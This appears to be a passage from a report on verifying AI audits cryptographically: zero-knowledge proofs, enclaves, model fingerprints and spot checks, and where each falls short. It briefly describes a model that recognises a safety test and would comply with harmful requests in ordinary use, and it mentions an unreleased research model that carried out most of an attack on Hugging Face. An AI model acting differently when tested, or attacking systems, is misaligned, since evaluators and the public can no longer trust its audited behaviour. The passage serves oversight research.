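The proof establishes that the provider knows some w and r for which

C = Commit(w, r) and F(w) = s

and it reveals nothing else about w. A provider that ran the test on different weights, or changed the score, could not produce a valid proof without breaking the underlying cryptography.

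The same method can prove that the weights came from training on a particular dataset to which the provider has also published a commitment. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. An audit of whether a set of 1,020 flower photographs contained a copyright holder's pictures cost $108. Another audit, which trained a film recommender twice to see how its suggestions would change, cost $8,456.

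Those models are tiny by today's standards, but the technique has also been applied to language models. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours per pass. A provider can check a whole answer in one pass, so a test with 1,000 answers would take roughly 800 days on one machine, or eight days on 100. This crude estimate suggests that a short test of a frontier model would be possible but expensive, though memory could become a problem long before time does.

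Proofs of training are further behind because training involves an enormous number of passes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient proof of training for large language models.

Other cryptographic methods are even less practical. Several parties can compute a result together without revealing their data to each other, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer network this way could require five petabytes of communication, costing $450,000 in network fees. Tlaie and Farrell judge that computing directly on encrypted data is far from ready for modern language models.

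A zero-knowledge audit also has two drawbacks that faster computers won't fix. First, the provider runs the test, so it sees the questions. It can't change the committed weights, but it can train its next model on those questions, so the auditor has to write new ones each time. Second, the method of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR.

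*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends enclaves when the parties trust the hardware, and full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks when they refuse to trust any hardware and want evidence they can re-examine later. For frontier models, enclaves are clearly the better choice today. A zero-knowledge proof would be justified for a narrow question in a serious dispute, such as whether a provider gave a court the same weights it had committed to a year earlier.

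### Linking the tested model to the one in use

All these methods can produce an accurate result about the wrong model. A published fingerprint or commitment makes a switch of models detectable only if someone can check it against the model customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues also use an enclave to run the model for customers. The enclave starts only if the fingerprint of the loaded model matches the one in the audit log. Each answer comes with a signed message that links the customer's question, the answer, the model and its audit score. Microsoft already sells a similar Azure service, which runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

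This requires the provider to run its whole service in enclaves. At the 3% overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured, a hypothetical provider that spends $10 billion a year running its models would pay about $300 million more. Spot checks would be cheaper. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider runs its service normally and an enclave on its premises recomputes samples that the customer picks. If the provider used another model for one answer in ten, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it, as long as the provider couldn't predict which answers the customer would pick.

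Fingerprints are also too sensitive to show whether a change matters. Correcting one weight changes the fingerprint as completely as replacing the model does. Since providers update their models often, a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new audit and who makes that judgement. Otherwise, it would again be relying on the provider's word that the new version is similar enough to the old one.

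The audited version may also differ from the deployed one for practical reasons. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it in the enclave, and the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original. Their system can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

Even a perfect link covers only the models that a provider offers to customers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and no customer could have checked its fingerprint. To cover such models, the provider would have to register them when it creates them, and an auditor would have to search the provider's servers for unregistered ones.

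### Poor tests and hidden copies

A valid proof shows that the provider ran the test correctly, but not that the test was any good. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed model's score rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if the auditor ignores answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and an enclave would sign either figure. It would also sign an accurate report that a model refused 1,000 harmful requests, even if the model had recognised the test and would have complied in ordinary use.

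Reusing old test questions is especially risky. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a provider that knows the test data in advance can earn a valid certificate for a model that does far worse on new data. An auditor should therefore choose fresh questions after the provider has committed to its weights.

Cryptography is least useful for checking whether a provider protects its weights. An enclave can keep its copy secret, but the provider uploaded that copy from somewhere else, and nobody can prove mathematically that no other copy exists on a forgotten server or an employee's laptop. The people who used Mythos without permission got in with a contractor's working login, so a hardware attestation would still have passed.

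These methods also mostly can't verify whether a provider follows its own safety framework. An enclave can sign a test result, but the signature doesn't show whether the responsible executive read the result before approving the release, or whether staff felt free to object.

Commitments can still make records more reliable. If a provider published a commitment to its access logs every evening, it could not rewrite an old entry without an auditor noticing, and the logs would stay secret until the audit. This would largely solve the problem of providers deleting evidence after they hear that inspectors are coming. It would not reveal a copy that was never logged. To find one, an auditor would still have to inspect the servers, interview the people who run them and try to break in.
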